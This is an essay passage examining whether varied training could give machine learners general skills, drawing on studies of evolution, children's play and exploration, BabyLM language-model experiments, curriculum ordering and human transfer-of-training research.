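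This account undermines two of Ngo's premises, that evolution is part of human learning and that adults reuse what they gained from it. If Pope is right, modern people are new learners with much the same design as their ancestors, and they train from birth on different data rather than transferring skills from the ancestral environment to offices. Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to this store of data, which people expanded through culture and science. An accountant's skills may therefore come largely from growing up among people who read, count and keep records, with little far transfer from hunting.

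Some research on learning fits Pope's division. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) combined simulated natural selection with ordinary training. The evolved networks did no better than a baseline before further training, but improved very quickly with it. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) proposes that advanced abilities evolved through adjustments to simple learning mechanisms, especially those that combine separate elements into larger units.

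The division is less clear in machines, because pretraining gives a network facts but can also change how it learns afterwards. In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, for example, practice with stacks helped only when it came before training on text. DeepMind's AdA learned new tasks within a few attempts without any change to its parameters, so training had in effect built a learner. Ngo could therefore reply that varied training might do for a machine some of what evolution did for people, but that claim would need evidence from machines.

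### Play without a score

Childhood seems a better comparison, because a child is a single learner who accumulates knowledge. Children also spend years on activities with no economic value. By about age seven, chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat, while children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15. Gopnik argues that this long delay gives children time to explore.

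Any learner has to choose between exploring and using what it already knows. Someone who always goes to the same restaurant eats reliably well but never finds a better one. The usual advice from computer science is to explore widely at first and settle down later, because early discoveries can be used for longer. Gopnik thinks human life follows this pattern. Adults feed and protect children, so children can try things that don't work.

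In one of the experiments Gopnik describes, a machine lit up when someone put the right blocks on it. Participants saw evidence either that single blocks worked or that only combinations did, and then had to operate the machine with new blocks. Children and adults learned the single-block rule equally well, but children were much better than adults at learning the less expected rule about combinations.

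In another experiment, some blocks earned a reward and others brought a penalty, depending on both colour and pattern. After one loss, adults tended to blame a single feature, such as being black, and avoided every black block, so they never found out that only the striped black ones brought a penalty. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

Gopnik acknowledges that adults do better on nearly all laboratory tasks and that children are worse at making useful tools. But Tóth-Fáber, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal evidence for decreasing statistical learning abilities across childhood*, report that the ability to pick up statistical patterns declines as children grow, which is further evidence of an early advantage in some kinds of learning.

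Machines show something like the adult tendency to settle on an answer too early. Ordinary reinforcement learning on logic puzzles made Maniparambil and colleagues' model propose fewer hypotheses, and a bonus for unusual solutions partly reversed this. But most training on games has little in common with play as Gopnik describes it, because play by definition isn't aimed at a particular goal. A model that trains on Snake is rewarded only for good moves, which in that respect makes its training more like adult work. Exploration doesn't guarantee general skills either. OpenAI's comparison agents, which trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations, did slightly worse than the hide-and-seek agents on three of the five new tasks.

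It is also uncertain how much children gain from play. Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed the research on pretend play in 2013 and found little good evidence that it is crucial to development. Pretend play may be one of several ways to acquire the same skills, or may only accompany them.

### What children are ready to learn

Children explore selectively. The developmental psychologist David Bjorklund argues that they start with simple biases that make some things easier to learn than others, and that experience turns these biases into skills. In one study he describes, infants watched videos of snakes and other animals while hearing a frightened or a happy voice. They looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but the voice didn't affect how long they looked at the other animals. The infants seemed ready to learn to fear snakes, though they weren't afraid of them.

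Many of these biases help children learn from other people. By about nine months, infants share attention with an adult, following the adult's gaze to an object and then looking back at the adult. At around three, children begin to copy even the pointless steps in an adult's demonstration. Copying every step is a good way to learn a craft before understanding why each step matters.

Childhood is a poor example of training on arbitrary tasks. In *Evolution and education*, Geary distinguishes abilities that evolved, such as speech and recognising faces, from abilities that cultures invented, such as reading and algebra. Children develop the evolved abilities largely through their own play and social life, but they usually need instruction and effort to learn the invented ones. For example, playing with a bow and arrow helps a child learn to shoot, but playing with books doesn't teach a child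 to sound out unfamiliar words.

If Geary is right, play mostly produces near transfer, because evolution gave children an interest in activities that resemble what adults in traditional societies do, such as hunting and managing friendships. Play largely doesn't provide the skills that matter most to Ngo's argument, such as those of an engineer or a company head. A developer who chose a thousand games at random would lack the biases that guide children and couldn't be sure that the games resembled the work the learner would later do.

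A child has a body and can drop a cup to see what happens, whereas a language model learns about falling cups only from text. Adults notice what the child has misunderstood. The child also chooses many of its own goals, which keeps it practising things it can almost do.

A language model trains on far more text than a person could read. Reading 10 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 76,000 years. The model can therefore learn from text things that people learn from experience or never learn at all. So a child's success with little data doesn't show that a network could manage with as little, and more text might still fix a network's failure at something children find easy.

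### Giving a network a child's share of words

Researchers can at least remove the difference in how much language children and models learn from. *Findings Of The Babylm Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announces the fourth year of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on no more than 100 million words.

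*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that supplied a 100-million-word collection for training models. Speech to children made up 29 million of those words, and most of the rest came from children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopaedia in simple English. Some of the resulting models judged grammar about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they scored well below both that model and people on tests of language understanding.

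More importantly for Ngo's argument, the models couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test them this way but gave up. They note that the parts of a network needed for this kind of learning usually appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So a network trained on as much text as a child encounters can learn much of grammar without gaining the quick learning that makes childhood an attractive comparison.

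The 2025 competition also tested whether a teacher helps. In one baseline, a student model continued passages of text, and a larger Llama model corrected its grammar and coherence. The student averaged 37.3 overall, compared with 36.2 for a model of the same design trained only on text. A model with a better network design, also without a teacher, reached 43.5. The teacher had been trained on an enormous amount of text, so the student's small gain doesn't show what a network can learn from a child's experience alone.

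Adding pictures didn't help either, and the best baseline with images averaged only 31.1. This is weak evidence against learning through the senses, because the ready-made image features supplied by the competition may have limited the models, and training on captioned photographs is very different from handling objects.

Perhaps children learn quickly because of how adults speak to them. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small model, BabyBERTa, on 5 million words of speech to children. It did about as well on grammar tests as a standard model trained on 6,000 times as many words. This shows that a model can learn grammar efficiently from speech to children, but not that such speech works better than other simple text.

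In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank compared models trained on 29 million words of speech to children with models trained on subtitles, Wikipedia, invented dialogues and a mixture of sources. Speech to children had no special advantage. They concluded that children probably learn much more from their data, rather than having better data. If so, developers can't reproduce the benefits of childhood just by training models on what children hear.

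### Starting with easy material

Parents and schools start with simple material, so developers might do the same. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language, where verbs had to agree with their subjects even when a clause came between them. The network failed when he trained it on the full language from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added more complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language when he limited its memory to a few words at first and gradually lengthened it. Elman suggested that children's limited memories might help them in the same way.

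Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found the opposite in 1999. Their networks learned best from the full language. Starting with simple sentences did more harm as Rohde and Plaut made the language more like English by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. These limits gave the networks clues that connected distant words. Rohde and Plaut also suggested that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its initial parameters were too small.

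Later evidence mostly supports Rohde and Plaut. Feng, Goodman and Frank found that arranging conversations by the child's age made little difference, although the order of sentences within a conversation did matter. Ordering the material was again the most popular approach in the 2025 BabyLM competition, but Charpentier and colleagues report that the best results came from changes to the network or the training objective. One winning model's training focused on the words it predicted least well.

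Yet in XLand, choosing tasks at the right level of difficulty was essential. The type of feedback probably explains the difference. A network that predicts text can learn something from every word, even in a sentence that is too hard for it, whereas an agent needs tasks at which it sometimes succeeds. The order of training material therefore probably matters more for games and simulated jobs than for pretraining on text.

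### How little practice transfers in people

Psychologists have mostly found that adults and schoolchildren don't gain general skills from varied tasks, though one might expect them to if that were how people first gained such skills. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres. They improved only 44% as much on other shapes of the same size as on the practised rectangles, and 30% as much on larger rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share the same elements.

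Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet later published a series of meta-analyses of chess, music and memory training. The table shows the trained group's average advantage in standard deviations, where 0.1 equals 1.5 IQ points. The last row comes from Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis of schooling.

| Training | Skills tested | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chess lessons | Maths, reading and cognitive skills | 0.34 |
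| Music lessons | School subjects and cognitive skills | 0.16 |
| Memory training in children | Similar memory tasks | 0.46 |
| Memory training in children | Other skills | 0.12 |
| One more year of education | Intelligence tests | 0.08 to 0.35 |

Few of the studies behind the chess result gave the comparison group another new activity, so children may have done better after chess lessons because they enjoyed the attention or expected to improve. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools and found no effect on maths a year after the lessons ended. Similarly, in a larger analysis published in 2020, Sala and Gobet found that the benefit of music training fell to about zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the others a different activity.

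Schooling is the main exception. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined data on over 600,000 people from studies designed to separate the effect of education from the tendency of cleverer people to stay in school longer. Studies that controlled for earlier test scores found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points per year of schooling. Studies of changes in the school leaving age found 2.1, and comparisons of children just old enough or just too young to start school found 5.2. The benefits seemed to last into old age.

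If a year of school contains 900 hours of lessons and a chess course 30, chess would have to be far more effective per hour than school to produce a similar effect, which is another reason to doubt the 0.34. School is also much more varied than chess, but its effect may not support Ngo, because school includes plenty of direct practice at things intelligence tests measure, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found that education was linked to higher scores on particular kinds of test, but not to the general factor that the tests share. Part of the gain from school may therefore be near transfer to several skills.

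People can learn some kinds of abstraction without school. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* reports that formal education had only limited effects on how well Tsimane' children in Bolivia, many of whom had little schooling, found the rules behind patterns. Fishing, preparing food and conversation may already provide a lot of practice at finding rules. Other studies, however, have found that even a little schooling can greatly improve performance on some generalisation tasks.

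These findings weaken one reason for training models on games. Xie and colleagues, for example, cited research suggesting that people gain transferable cognitive skills from playing, but studies disagree on this. In 2018, Benoit Bediou and colleagues reported that training on action video games improved perception and other cognitive skills by about a third of a standard deviation. In a broader analysis the same year, Sala, Gobet and Kaan Tatlidil found no evidence that playing video games improves cognitive ability.

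People's failure to benefit in these studies doesn't show that machines will fail too. The participants already had years of childhood experience, so the studies measure what one more activity adds to an experienced learner. They can't show what the earlier experience contributed, because no comparison group lacked it. A chess course for a ten-year-old is more like a short period of reinforcement learning on a pretrained model than like pretraining.

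Humans still prove that a learner can acquire general skills and use them in jobs its ancestors never did. Observer selection makes it hard to say how likely this was. It is equally hard to tell what produces these skills, because every capable adult has inherited biases, a childhood, other people's knowledge and usually some schooling, and no ethical experiment could take one of these away to see what remained. Researchers can run such experiments on machines by removing one part of the training and repeating the rest.
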